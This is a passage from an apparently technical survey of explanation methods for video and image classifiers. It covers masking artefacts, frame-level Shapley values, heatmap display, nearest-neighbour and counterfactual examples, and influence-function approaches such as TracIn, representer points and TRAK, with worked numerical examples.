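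The generator alone reduced the gap on UCF101 from 25 points to 9. With frame selection added, the gap was 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics. The crude way of removing motion therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent need for it on UCF101 and two-thirds on Kinetics. For about 40% of the classes in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics, accuracy without motion was within a point of the original. Among the UCF101 classes, motion mattered least for walking a dog, since the dog is visible in any frame, and most for push-ups.

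The remaining 6 and 5 points don't reflect all of C3D's use of movement, because the generator adds plausible movement around the person. On UCF101 the generator helped most with juggling. If C3D relies on seeing the balls move, the generator supplies that movement, and the reliance doesn't show up in the gap. The gap reflects only motion that the generator could not guess from a still frame. Frame selection is also open to doubt. When Huang and colleagues used the correct label to choose the frame, a single frame plus the generator beat the whole original clip by 11 points on Kinetics, and they could see nothing distinctive about the chosen frames. They thought this might be related to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network confidently wrong.

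The size of the effect also depends on the dataset. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) argues that the apparent importance of motion in earlier experiments reflected the mix of categories in popular datasets. It identified the classes that people can't recognise without temporal information, and models ranked differently on those classes than on the full datasets. Removing frames in a way that seems harmless on UCF101 could do much more damage on those classes.

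This evidence doesn't show that masking or marking causes more problems for video than for other inputs. Hooker and colleagues also found very large artefacts in still images, but they removed pixels instead of motion, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.

### Keeping a mask steady over time

Masking part of the picture also requires deciding how the mask should change from frame to frame. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapts extremal perturbation, which searches for the best region to leave unblurred. The simplest extension to video sets one total unblurred area for the whole clip, which the search divides among the frames. Some frames then keep large areas and others almost nothing. The search can also produce an adversarial mask, whose odd pattern gives a high score without keeping the evidence the model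 normally uses.

Their remedy is an extra term that favours masks that change smoothly. The mask M has a value between 0 (blur) and 1 (keep) for every pixel of every frame. The search looks for the mask that minimises

λ₁ L_S(M) + λ₂ L_K(M) − Φ(M ⊗ X)

Here Φ(M ⊗ X) is the model's probability for the label when mask M covers clip X, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the other two terms. L_S is small when the mask keeps the chosen share of the pixels. L_K controls smoothness in three steps:

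1. Move a small ellipsoid, which covers several frames as well as an area of the picture, through the mask, and average the mask values inside it at each position.
2. Sort these averages from highest to lowest.
3. Take the squared distance between the sorted list and a list of ones followed by zeros.

A patch that appears in only one frame fills a small part of the ellipsoid, so its average is far from 1 and the mask receives a penalty. A region that lasts for several frames and moves gradually can fill the ellipsoid and receive little penalty. Li and colleagues rejected the simpler idea of penalising differences between frames because it tends to force the same mask on every frame.

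In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the smoothness term by restoring pixels to a featureless clip in order of importance and averaging the label's probability along the way. For a network with 3D filters on part of UCF101, the term raised this average from 0.761 to 0.805. It made little difference for a recurrent network (0.566 to 0.575), which Li and colleagues attributed to 3D filters being more sensitive to changes in the input. On clips from Something-Something, the 3D network averaged 0.389 with the smoothed masks, compared with 0.54 for Grad-CAM, which does not alter the clip. The test tends to give higher scores to large unbroken regions like those in Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead.

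The opposite test, which deletes pixels, was not used because it gave random heatmaps better scores than Grad-CAM. In one clip, deleting a random 20% of the pixels lowered the network's score more than deleting the regions Grad-CAM marked, even though the random deletion left the action easier for a person to recognise.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared six methods that explain by removal, using three networks and three datasets. They produced 2,700 explanations, including those from four existing methods added for comparison. All six removal methods hid regions with the same blur, so the results can't show which filling is best, but they do suggest how much to hide at once. The worst method hid all but one of about 200 regions. On a test that deletes the regions a method ranked highest, where a lower score is better, it scored between 0.40 and 0.50 depending on the network. LIME, which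 hid about half the regions at a time, scored between 0.15 and 0.19. Gaya-Morey and colleagues attribute the worst method's scores to heavy blurring, which left the clips so far off-distribution that even the crucial region could not restore the prediction. They suspect a milder form of the same problem in SHAP, which did worse than LIME. Their scoring used the same blur as the explanations, and Ademi and colleagues had found that this kind of match makes a method look better than it is.

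Some methods instead use optical flow to make the hidden patch follow an object. Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out that this works poorly with camera cuts and objects that enter late. It also can't show when the object mattered, because the patch covers the object for the entire clip.

### Dividing the credit among frames

In *Play Fair*, Price and Damen (2020) computed a Shapley value for each frame, which requires the model's score for many subsets of the frames. They used models that can take any number of frames rather than fill the gaps with stand-in frames, because the choice of stand-in has a large effect on the values.

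If the model can't do this, they build one that can from small networks, one for single frames, one for pairs, and so on up to groups of eight. To score three frames, the new model takes the first network's average output over the single frames, the second network's average over the three possible pairs, and the third network's output for all three together. It then averages these three results. With no frames, a label's score is its frequency in the training data, so the frame values add up to the difference between the clip's score and that frequency.

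In a clip of someone closing a cupboard, the highest values went to the first frame, where the door was open, and the frame where it had just shut. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked only the first frame. In other clips, some frames had negative values, meaning that adding those frames lowered the score on average.

Wijayasingha objects in *MoCKEFA* that anyone who builds a new model for this purpose explains the new model instead of the original. The objection doesn't apply if the new model also makes the decisions, as it did in Price and Damen's experiments. But the method can't help someone who has to explain a fixed-length model already in use. It also works best on models that process frames separately before combining them. On models with 3D filters, it gives values to short stretches of video instead of single frames.

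Shapley values can be misleading when frames are nearly identical. If ten frames show the same knife over the same board, they share the credit equally and each looks unimportant. *MoCKEFA* deals with this by merging neighbouring frames if one of them can replace the group without weakening the prediction, then dividing the credit among the representatives. On UCF101, an average of 4.5 frames out of 16 preserved the predicted label for 98% of clips. On Something-Something, about 6.5 frames preserved it for 90.5%.

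In *Sufficient Frame Subsets*, Wijayasingha looks for the fewest frames that keep the label's probability from falling by more than a tenth, and freezes them to fill the gaps. One UCF101 network needed only 1.1 frames on average and lost about one point of accuracy. Huang and colleagues had lost 25 points with a single frame on the same dataset, though with a different network, so the choice of frame matters a great deal. But the frames chosen for Wijayasingha's network also raised the label's probability by about 40% on average compared with the full clip. If the model is more confident on a frozen clip than on the real one, it is doubtful whether the frozen clip explains the original decision. *MoCKEFA* adds to this doubt, because its explanations were worse on average when merging frames had made the model more confident.

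Removing frames can still be informative. V-JEPA 2, a recent video model, labelled a clip as "stuffing something into something" when the person was only pretending. The frames that supported this label came mainly from early in the clip, before the person took the object back out of the backpack. When Wijayasingha kept only the frames that supported the correct label, the probability of that label rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The experiment identified the moment the model had overlooked, but it required altering the clip.

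Video-language models, which answer written questions about clips, raise the same issues. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) computed Shapley values for the frames together with the question and the possible answers. Single frames contributed little compared with the text, and the signs of their values were often counterintuitive. In one case the answer was the jack of spades, and a frame that showed the card had a value near zero. If similar frames shared the credit, each would look unimportant even if the model used the video. That explanation is less likely for the jack of spades if few frames showed the card, and the model may have answered that question from the text alone.

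### Colours on a moving picture

Even a heatmap that comes from an unaltered clip can be hard to interpret once it is displayed. The main difficulty, as Hiley and colleagues complained, is that a red patch over a moving knife could mean that the model used either the knife's shape or its movement. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also warn that green marks are hard to tell apart from green objects in the scene. Like many others, they stretch each heatmap over the full range of colours, which can make weak evidence look as vivid as strong evidence.

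Gaya-Morey and colleagues summarise two attempts by Hiley's group to separate appearance from motion. The first, in 2019, repeated each frame to fill a whole clip and computed the relevance of its pixels. Nothing moves in such a clip, so any relevance should come from appearance. But a frozen clip is the kind of input that distorted Huang's first measurement. Hiley's group later found weaknesses in this method and proposed selective relevance, which works on the finished heatmap and does not alter the clip. It discards regions where the relevance hardly changes over time and treats the rest as motion. But if a model recognises a knife purely by its shape and someone carries it across the picture, the relevance moves with the knife and the method wrongly counts it as motion. The two masks of Vasu and colleagues also separate appearance from motion, but they alter the clip.

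Saliency tubes don't separate them, but they show how relevance moves. The method works much like Grad-CAM, but on the last layer of 3D filters, so the relevant regions form a tube that runs through time. Drawing the frames as a staggered stack can show the tube's whole path in one still picture, although Hiley and colleagues found this cluttered.

In the *REVEX* tests, saliency tubes could not run on TimeSformer. On the two networks where they could, their deletion scores (0.17 and 0.22) were fairly close to LIME's (0.15 and 0.17), and they took less than five seconds per clip. Heatmaps from late layers can also be very coarse in time. In a 3D network that Li and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM's map for a 16-frame clip had only two time steps. Stretching such a map over the whole clip makes its timing look far more precise than it is.

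### A habit at the edges of the clip

In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) used heatmaps to explain C3D's predictions without masking the videos. They applied a form of relevance propagation to 1,000 test videos from Sports-1M, a collection of YouTube videos of 487 sports. They added up the relevance in each of a clip's 16 frames, then averaged over all the clips. Judging by the curve they fitted, the frames at the two ends had roughly twice as much relevance as those in the middle, which no single clip would have made obvious. A gradient heatmap also showed this border effect. An untrained copy of the network showed the opposite pattern, so the effect came from training.

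Anders and colleagues think that 16 consecutive frames cover too little of the video, and that the network learned to rely on the ends for hints of what lies beyond them. If so, sampling the frames further apart should weaken the effect, and it did. Taking every second frame also raised accuracy by about one point from 60%, without retraining (counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five). With larger steps, the border effect kept shrinking but accuracy fell again, so weakening the effect does not by itself make the network more accurate.

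They also found that the network tended to favour later frames, mostly in clips from the start of a video. They suspect it had learned to ignore title screens.

Three training clips retrieved as an explanation would probably not have revealed the border effect. Even if the clips had matched the query clip well from beginning to end, they would not have shown the viewer that the first and last frames counted most.

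## Explaining by similar examples

The simplest example method looks up training examples that the network treats much like the query input. It is a fair test of premise 3, which holds that example methods run the model only on real inputs. Before anyone asks for an explanation, a program runs the trained network on every training clip and stores the embeddings. To explain a decision, it then takes four steps:

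1. Run the network once on the unaltered query clip, which gives both the label and the clip's embedding.
2. Measure how close that embedding is to each stored one.
3. Rank the training clips from nearest to farthest.
4. Show the first few, usually with their labels.

This basic method doesn't mask, blur or replace anything, so premise 3 is true of it, as it was of the method Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia patients. But someone still has to decide what "near" means, and the clips shown depend on that decision.

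### What counts as near

Two measures are common. The Euclidean distance between embeddings a and b is the length of the straight line between them, and smaller means nearer:

d(a, b) = √ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ² )

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree about which example is nearest, even when embeddings have only two numbers. For example, the query could be (1, 1), with example A at (2, 2) and example B at (1, 0.6). The Euclidean distance from the query is √2, or about 1.41, to A and 0.4 to B, so B is nearer. The cosine similarity to the query is 1 for A and 1.6 / (1.414 × 1.166), or about 0.97, for B, so A is nearer by that measure.

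When the embedding comes from the last layer before the output, Euclidean distance counts a difference in confidence that cosine similarity ignores. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, plus a constant. Doubling the embedding doubles the weighted sums, so if we ignore the constants, A gets the same label as the query by a wider margin.

Either formula also works on raw pixels, but the result would describe only the data and would not explain the model. Replacing the network with one that labelled the onion clip "washing dishes" would not change the pixel distances, so the retrieved clips would stay the same.

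The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Early layers of an image network respond mostly to stripes, colours and textures, and later ones to objects and their parts. Neighbours at an early layer might show a similar-looking kitchen, while neighbours at a late layer might show the same action. Like the choice of filling in a masking method, the choice of layer can change the explanation while the model and the query stay the same. The consequences are milder because two clips that are close at the wrong layer are still close at that layer, whereas a score for a greyed image may reflect nothing that happened when the model made its decision.

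### Which measures depend on the model

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, put 14 measures through three tests on images, text and tables.

The first test ranks the training examples for a query twice, once with the trained network and once with a copy whose parameters are random. If a measure depends on what the network learned, the two rankings should be nearly unrelated. The second test checks whether the top example belongs to the class the network predicted for the query. For the third test, Hanawa and colleagues merged a dataset's classes at random into two groups and trained networks to tell the groups apart. They then checked whether the top example for, say, a cat was another cat, not just another member of the cat's group.

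| Measure | Depends on the model? | Right class (%) | Right subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | No | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Euclidean, all hidden layers | Not reliably | 84.8 | 69.1 |
| Cosine, raw input | No | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Not reliably | 87.1 | 73.8 |
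| Dot product, last hidden layer | Not reliably | 57.9 | 28.4 |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6 | 75.3 |

The last hidden layer was much better than raw inputs at finding the right class but no better at finding the right subclass. Training a network only to separate two groups does little to keep cats distinct from other members of their group in that layer. Using all the layers recovered some subclass detail. But on some datasets, the rankings from the trained and random networks then had a correlation above 0.7, probably because even a random network preserves much of the structure of its input.

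The dot product, Σ aᵢbᵢ, is the numerator of the cosine formula, without the division by length. If we add a third example, C, at (10, 1) to the earlier case, its dot product with the query is 11, against 4 for A and 1.6 for B. C therefore ranks first, although its cosine of 0.77 is the lowest of the three. A long enough embedding can outrank better matches for almost any query. Hanawa and colleagues found this in practice. Influence functions, the example method Hiley and colleagues discussed, also have the form of a dot product, and they returned the same few extreme images for many queries, whatever their class.

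The best performer was the cosine of gradients. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, once for the query (with the network's own answer as the label) and once for each training example, and compares their directions. This method also leaves the query unaltered. It scored almost perfectly on the class test, but that result should be discounted somewhat because the calculation uses the labels. For a simple linear classifier, the measure equals the cosine of the two inputs times the cosine of their errors, where an error is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. For example, if the only labels are "onions" and "skiing", and the network gives the query "onions" with probability 0.9, the query's error is (−0.1, 0.1). A training clip of onions that gets 0.6 for onions has the error (−0.4, 0.4), and the cosine between the errors is 1. A skiing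 clip that gets 0.8 for skiing has the error (0.2, −0.2), and the cosine is −1. The skiing clip therefore gets a negative score because of its label, however closely it resembles the query.

Hanawa and colleagues wanted the second and third tests to show only whether an explanation is plausible, and returning the right class makes it so. But returning the right class can also make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a network places a photograph of a cat among the dogs and only just labels it "cat". A search at the last layer would return a dog, which looks like a mistake but shows how close the decision was. The cosine of gradients would almost certainly return a cat. Some of the 11 or 12% of cases that the last layer "failed" may be like this.

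### Searching among heatmaps

A plain distance gives every number in an embedding the same weight, even if the decision hardly depends on some of them. Suppose the score for "chopping onions" is twice the first number plus zero times the second. The query's embedding is (1, 5), and two training clips have (1, 0) and (0, 5). The second clip is nearer, at a distance of 1 compared with 5 for the first, but it matches the query only on the second number, which has no effect on the score. Multiplying each number by its weight gives (2, 0) for the query, (2, 0) for the first clip and (0, 0) for the second, so the first clip now matches the query exactly.

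In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) built a method on these products, which they call contributions. In a twin system, the network makes the prediction, and a separate nearest-neighbour search over the same training data finds the cases that explain it. Their search, COLE, compares contributions instead of embeddings. When several layers lie between the features and the output, no single weight connects them, so COLE estimates the contributions with a heatmap method. In effect, it looks for training examples with similar heatmaps. The heatmaps cover the input columns for tables and the features at a late layer, not the pixels, for images.

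Kenny and Keane compared ways of weighting the search by using the retrieved cases to predict a label and counting how often it matched the network's. The table gives the average over seven tabular datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Source of the weights | Runs the model on altered inputs? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain distance) | No | 0.911 |
| Nugent and Cunningham's local linear model | Yes | 0.933 |
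| Setting each feature to zero | Yes | 0.944 |
| Shifting each feature up and down | Yes | 0.949 |
| COLE with relevance propagation | No | 0.979 |
| COLE with integrated gradients | Yes, on the way from a reference | 0.987 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | No, but compares activity with a zero reference | 0.990 |

On five image tests, the search agreed with the network 84.9% of the time with plain embeddings and 99.6% with DeepLIFT contributions. Kenny and Keane deliberately chose datasets on which plain distance did badly, so it may do better elsewhere. They also removed training cases that the network misclassified, although leaving them in barely changed the ranking of the methods. High agreement is also partly a result of how COLE works. It computes contributions to the label that the network predicted, so inputs with different predictions get their contributions from different outputs, which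 tends to separate them. The scores are therefore better evidence that the retrieved cases share the query's label than that they share the reasons for it.

Still, the results are useful for premise 3. Relevance propagation needs only the unaltered input and came within about a hundredth of the best score, so a twin system can do well without altering the input. But a designer could equally use LIME or SHAP, which do alter it, as did the early systems that chose cases by changing features. If LIME used black patches on the hair-colour classifier, for instance, the search would compare distorted heatmaps and return portraits that match the distortion. Poché and colleagues point out that any search among heatmaps is also open to the same doubts about faithfulness as the heatmaps themselves.

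Retrieved cases can be especially helpful when the network is wrong. One of Kenny and Keane's networks read a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest training cases were all zeros that looked like sixes. Seeing them makes the error easy to understand. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that in user studies, such cases improved people's view of the individual errors but not their low opinion of the model.

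### Training a network to name its examples

Twin systems add the search after training, whereas *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) builds the link to training examples into the network itself. After some shared layers, the network splits into two branches, one of which predicts the label as usual. The other, the index branch, has a separate output for each training example and is trained to identify each one by number. For a new image, the network shows the training image with the highest output in the index branch. In one version, this branch also receives the predicted label and chooses only among examples of that class.

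On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this version labelled 83.2% of images correctly, and its index branch recognised 99.4% of the training images. The second figure is weak evidence that the explanations are good, because it measures how well the network remembers images it has already seen, and a new image has no correct index number to check against.

Kayyam and colleagues describe the retrieved image as the one most likely to have contributed to the prediction, but nothing in the training measures contribution. The label branch also doesn't use the index branch's output. Where the two are connected, information passes from the label to the example, so the example cannot be the reason for the label. They also tested a single-branch network in which the example does determine the label, because the network first identifies a training image and then predicts that image's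 class. On CIFAR-10, this network's labels were right only 30.3% of the time when it was trained only to recognise individual images. Accuracy rose to 65.1% when training gave half the images the index of another image from the same class, but this was still well below the accuracy of the two-branch network.

Size is another obstacle. In the single-branch network for 60,000 handwritten digits, the final layer contains about 123 million of the 129 million parameters. Indexing fewer images makes a network smaller. Training on 30% of the digits hardly reduced label accuracy, but the index branch's top match then had the right class for only about 80% of test digits. A plain search through stored embeddings needs no extra outputs and works with a network already in use.

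### Examples from across the boundary

A similar example shows what the network treats like the query, but not how different an input would have to be to get another label. Counterfactuals and semi-factuals help to show that. A counterfactual has a different label from the query but is otherwise as close to it as possible. A semi-factual has the same label although it differs a good deal from the query. Keane and colleagues illustrate them with a farmer whose model predicts 23 tons of grass for the coming week. A similar example would be a past week with much the same weather and fertiliser that yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual might be that doubling the fertiliser would raise the yield to 28 tons. If extra fertiliser made no difference, a semi-factual would be that twice as much would still yield 23 tons.

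Similar examples, counterfactuals and semi-factuals can all be natural examples. Poché and colleagues define the natural counterfactual as the nearest training example for which the model predicts a different label, and the semi-factual as the farthest one for which it predicts the same label. They also want the semi-factual to lie near the decision boundary and in the direction of the counterfactual. For example, suppose the query is at 0 on a line and the model's decision changes at 5. Training examples with the query's label lie at −20, 1 and 4, and one with another label lies at 6. The similar example is 1 and the counterfactual is 6. The farthest example with the same label is −20, which gives no information about where the label changes, so the added condition selects 4 as the semi-factual. With real embeddings, even a semi-factual and counterfactual chosen this way can mislead, because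 the straight line between them may cross the boundary several times.

Natural counterfactuals often differ from the query in several ways, so a viewer can't tell which difference changed the label. The nearest clip with another label might show someone peeling potatoes in a different kitchen, with different hands, light and tools. Datasets are seldom dense enough to contain a pair that differs in only one respect, so most researchers have turned to generated counterfactuals. Native Guide, a method for signals such as heartbeat traces, combines the two approaches. It retrieves the nearest real trace with a different label, uses a heatmap to find the stretch of the signal that matters most, and adapts the query there until it becomes a counterfactual. Keane and colleagues attribute the plausibility of the results to starting from a real trace.

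A generated counterfactual can isolate a single difference, which a retrieved one rarely does. But it is an altered input, and the explanation relies on the model's response to a trace that nobody recorded, so the claim that Hiley and colleagues made for examples does not cover it. The claim only just covers some natural semi-factuals. Cunningham and Nugent's 2009 method, for example, altered the query to estimate where the decision boundary lay, then showed real cases near it.

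### Natural images against synthesised ones

Plausibility is one reason to prefer natural examples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people also learn more from them about the parts of a network. They studied feature maps, the grids of pattern strengths that Grad-CAM also uses. One popular way to show what a feature map responds to is to synthesise an image, starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the response. The alternative is to look up the real photographs with the highest response.

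Participants saw either synthesised or natural reference images, then chose which of two new photographs would also produce a strong response. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with natural images and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 gave the same ranking. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Natural images still gave better results when participants saw only one reference image, with 73% correct compared with about 65% for synthesised images.

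Natural references may have had an unfair advantage because the test photographs were also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, which is reasonable for explaining decisions about real clips. Many trials also showed images that produced the weakest response. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that this lets a person succeed by elimination, without knowing what the feature map responds to. For example, if the weakest images all show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, the other must be the answer. Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of natural images in 2020, because they also led in the trials without weak images.

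A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), weakened the case for natural images more seriously. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch over a different place, and chose which copy would produce the stronger response. That requires knowing which part of the image matters. Participants scored 60% with no reference images, 67% with synthesised ones, and 66 to 67% with natural photographs and other alternatives. Natural images no longer did better than synthesised ones, although the same team reproduced their advantage online with the original task. Photographs seem to help people recognise the kind of image a feature map responds to, but help them little in finding the part responsible. The correct answers in this test do come from masked images. Each patch had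 the average colour of what it covered, so some answers may reflect the patch as well as what it hid.

Synthesis has also improved since 2020. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) found its synthesised images easier for people to understand than those of earlier methods, so the original ten-point gap may no longer hold. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that the task was no easier with bigger models, more data or different training.

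These experiments support natural examples over generated ones, but only for some tasks. None of them compares examples with heatmaps. They also test explanations of what a part of a network responds to in general, rather than why the network made a particular decision.

### When the nearest example is a poor one

Some training example is always nearest to the query, even if none resembles it. Someone who films a machine chopping onions may get three clips of people using knives, because those are the closest clips in the training data. For this reason, Poché and colleagues list sparse data among the main limits of retrieval. Showing the distance could warn viewers, but displays usually leave it out. A number such as 0.4 would mean little to viewers on its own, so a display would have to compare it with the usual distance between a query and its nearest neighbour. It could also hide clips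 beyond a certain distance.

The model may also predict a different label for the retrieved example than for the query, so a clip meant to support "chopping onions" seems to contradict it. This can happen when the query is near the decision boundary or when the model misclassifies the training clip. In the second case, the clip's label in the dataset may still be "chopping onions", so a display that shows only this label would hide the mismatch. Restricting the search to examples with the same prediction avoids confusion, but it also removes the sign that the decision was close. Showing both the dataset's label and the model's prediction for each clip would keep that information but make the display busier.

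If a dataset contains several clips cut from one recording, these near-duplicates will have almost the same embedding and may fill all three places in the explanation. The viewer then sees what look like three separate examples, but they provide only as much evidence as one. A program can skip any candidate that is too similar to one it has already chosen, but the replacements will be less similar to the query.

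A near-duplicate of the query clip doesn't help narrow down what the network used, because the two clips share everything, including the objects and the background. It looks like an ideal match and will rank first under almost any similarity measure and at any layer, even in a comparison of raw pixels. It is useful for judging whether the network has met this input before. If it has, it may have memorised the label, and a viewer who took the match as proof of sound judgement would trust the network too much on new clips.

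## Explaining by influential training examples

An influential example is a training example that had a substantial effect on the model's decision. A similar example may not have had one, even if it matches the query closely. With a thousand other onion clips in the training data, the network might give the query the same label even if it had been trained without the nearest clip.

The direct way to find influential examples is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher removes one training example, retrains the network, records how much the loss on the query changes, and repeats this for every other example. For the first version of Kinetics, that would take 300,000 training runs. Influence functions, the method Hiley and colleagues had in mind, estimate these changes in loss from a single trained network. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to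 neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

### From an example's weight to the query's loss

Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimize the average loss over n training examples. The derivation is based on how the loss on the query q changes when the weight of one training example z in that average changes slightly.

1. Give z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ). Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n removes z completely.
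2. Find how the parameters move. At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss was zero. The extra term adds a gradient of ε∇L(z), so the parameters shift until the average loss produces an equal and opposite one. A small shift Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each part of the gradient changes with each parameter. Solving HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0 gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
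3. Find how the query's loss moves. For a small shift, it changes by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔ.

Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimate:

change in L(q) if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that removing z would raise the query's loss, so z helped. A negative result means the opposite. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. Where their average loss is nearly flat, removing z can move the parameters a long way, because the move barely raises that loss.

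A model with one parameter illustrates the calculation. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error. The best single prediction is the mean, 3. The query's true value is 4, so its loss is ½ × (3 − 4)² = 0.5. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H = 1. The gradient is 3 − 4 = −1 for the query and 3 − x for a training number x. The estimated change is therefore (1/3) × (−1) × (3 − x).

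| Number removed | New mean | Actual change in query loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | +2.625 | +1 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.667 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −0.375 | −0.333 |

The formula ranks the three numbers correctly and gets every sign right, but the sizes are wrong for two reasons. First, it underestimates how far the mean moves. When the 6 is removed, the mean moves from 3 to 1.5, but the formula predicts a move to 2 because it uses the weights of a three-number average although only two numbers remain. Second, it assumes that the query's loss changes linearly with the mean. A move to 1.5 would then raise the loss by 1.5, but the real loss curves upwards and rises by 2.625. Both errors shrink as the training set grows. With a thousand numbers, the estimated move would be only 0.1% too small.

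A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹∇L(q) once for each query, using repeated Hessian-vector products, and then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the inverse may not exist, so they add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal (damping).

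Influence functions take the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of a training example, not its contents. The derivative describes an infinitely small change in weight, and the method extrapolates from this to estimate the effect of removing the example. The 2019 paper by Hiley and colleagues wrongly describes the method as "discretely deriving" the loss with respect to each training input. Explaining a decision by the weights of its training examples alters no image, but Koh and Liang have a separate formula for changing the pixels of a training image, which they used to attack a classifier of dogs and fish. By altering a single training image too slightly for a person to notice, and retraining, they reversed the answer on 335 of 591 test images that the classifier had got right.

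Influential examples can look very different from the query. One of the training images that most helped the same classifier recognise a fish showed a dog. When another model learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some of the 7s it trained on made it less sure that a test image was a 7. Viewers who expect examples to resemble the query may find such images confusing, even when the influence estimates are accurate.

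The formula uses a loss, so it also needs a label for the query. With the true label, it shows which examples made the model more or less accurate on this input. To explain why the model chose "chopping onions", the loss should use the label the model gave, even if that label is wrong.

### TracIn, representer points and TRAK

Other methods avoid the full Hessian, but each of them approximates something slightly different.

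TracIn, from 2020, tracks how training on each example changes the query's loss. When training takes a step of size η on example z, the parameters move by −η∇L(z), so the query's loss falls by about η∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z). Adding this up over every step that used z would give the total reduction due to z. TracIn approximates that total from a few checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a sum of gradient products over those checkpoints. What z contributed during training can differ from the effect of leaving z out, because other onion clips might have taught the network the same thing a little later.

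Representer points, from 2018, divide up the score that the network has already computed. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty of λ times the squared size of the last layer's weights. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the examples. The weights for a label must then be a weighted sum of the training embeddings fᵢ, and the label's score for the query is

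score = Σ αᵢ × (fᵢᵀf_q)

where αᵢ is the negative of the rate at which example i's loss changes with the label's score, divided by 2λn. A training example therefore gets a large share if its embedding lines up with the query's and the network still fits it badly. The sum is exact for a last layer trained to its minimum. But it takes the embeddings as given, so it leaves out whatever an example taught the earlier layers.

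TRAK, from 2023, replaces the network with a linear model, because influence estimates are much more reliable for linear models. Close to the trained parameters, the network's output changes almost in proportion to any change in the parameters, so the network behaves like a linear model whose input features are the gradients of its output. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK compresses it by random projection. TRAK also usually averages the scores over several trained networks, in which case the scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce more than the particular network that made the decision.

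### Altering the training set instead

A critic of the 2019 argument could reply that influence functions only move the alteration from the input to the training set. Leave-one-out retraining keeps the query that masking would change, but it produces a different model. Koh and Liang define influence by asking what the model would have predicted without a training example, so it is misleading to suggest that this kind of explanation involves no alteration.

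The objection is correct, but the main harm of masking doesn't apply here. A grey patch causes trouble because the network never learned to handle one. A network trained on 49,999 photographs instead of 50,000 is still run on a real photograph of the kind it was trained on. Influence functions don't require training this second network, since all their gradients come from the original one, run on unaltered inputs. Premise 3 is therefore true of influence functions, and they can't produce perturbation artefacts of the kind that masking causes. They are subject to approximation error instead, because the formula can incorrectly estimate the effect of retraining.

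Estimating the effect of removing a group of examples is riskier. The usual estimate is the sum of the estimates for the group's members. In the example of the mean, removing the 1 and the 2 together has an estimated effect of −0.667 − 0.333 = −1 on the query's loss. But removing both leaves only the 6, so the prediction becomes 6 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 2. The estimate for the pair has the wrong sign, even though the estimate for each example alone has the right one.

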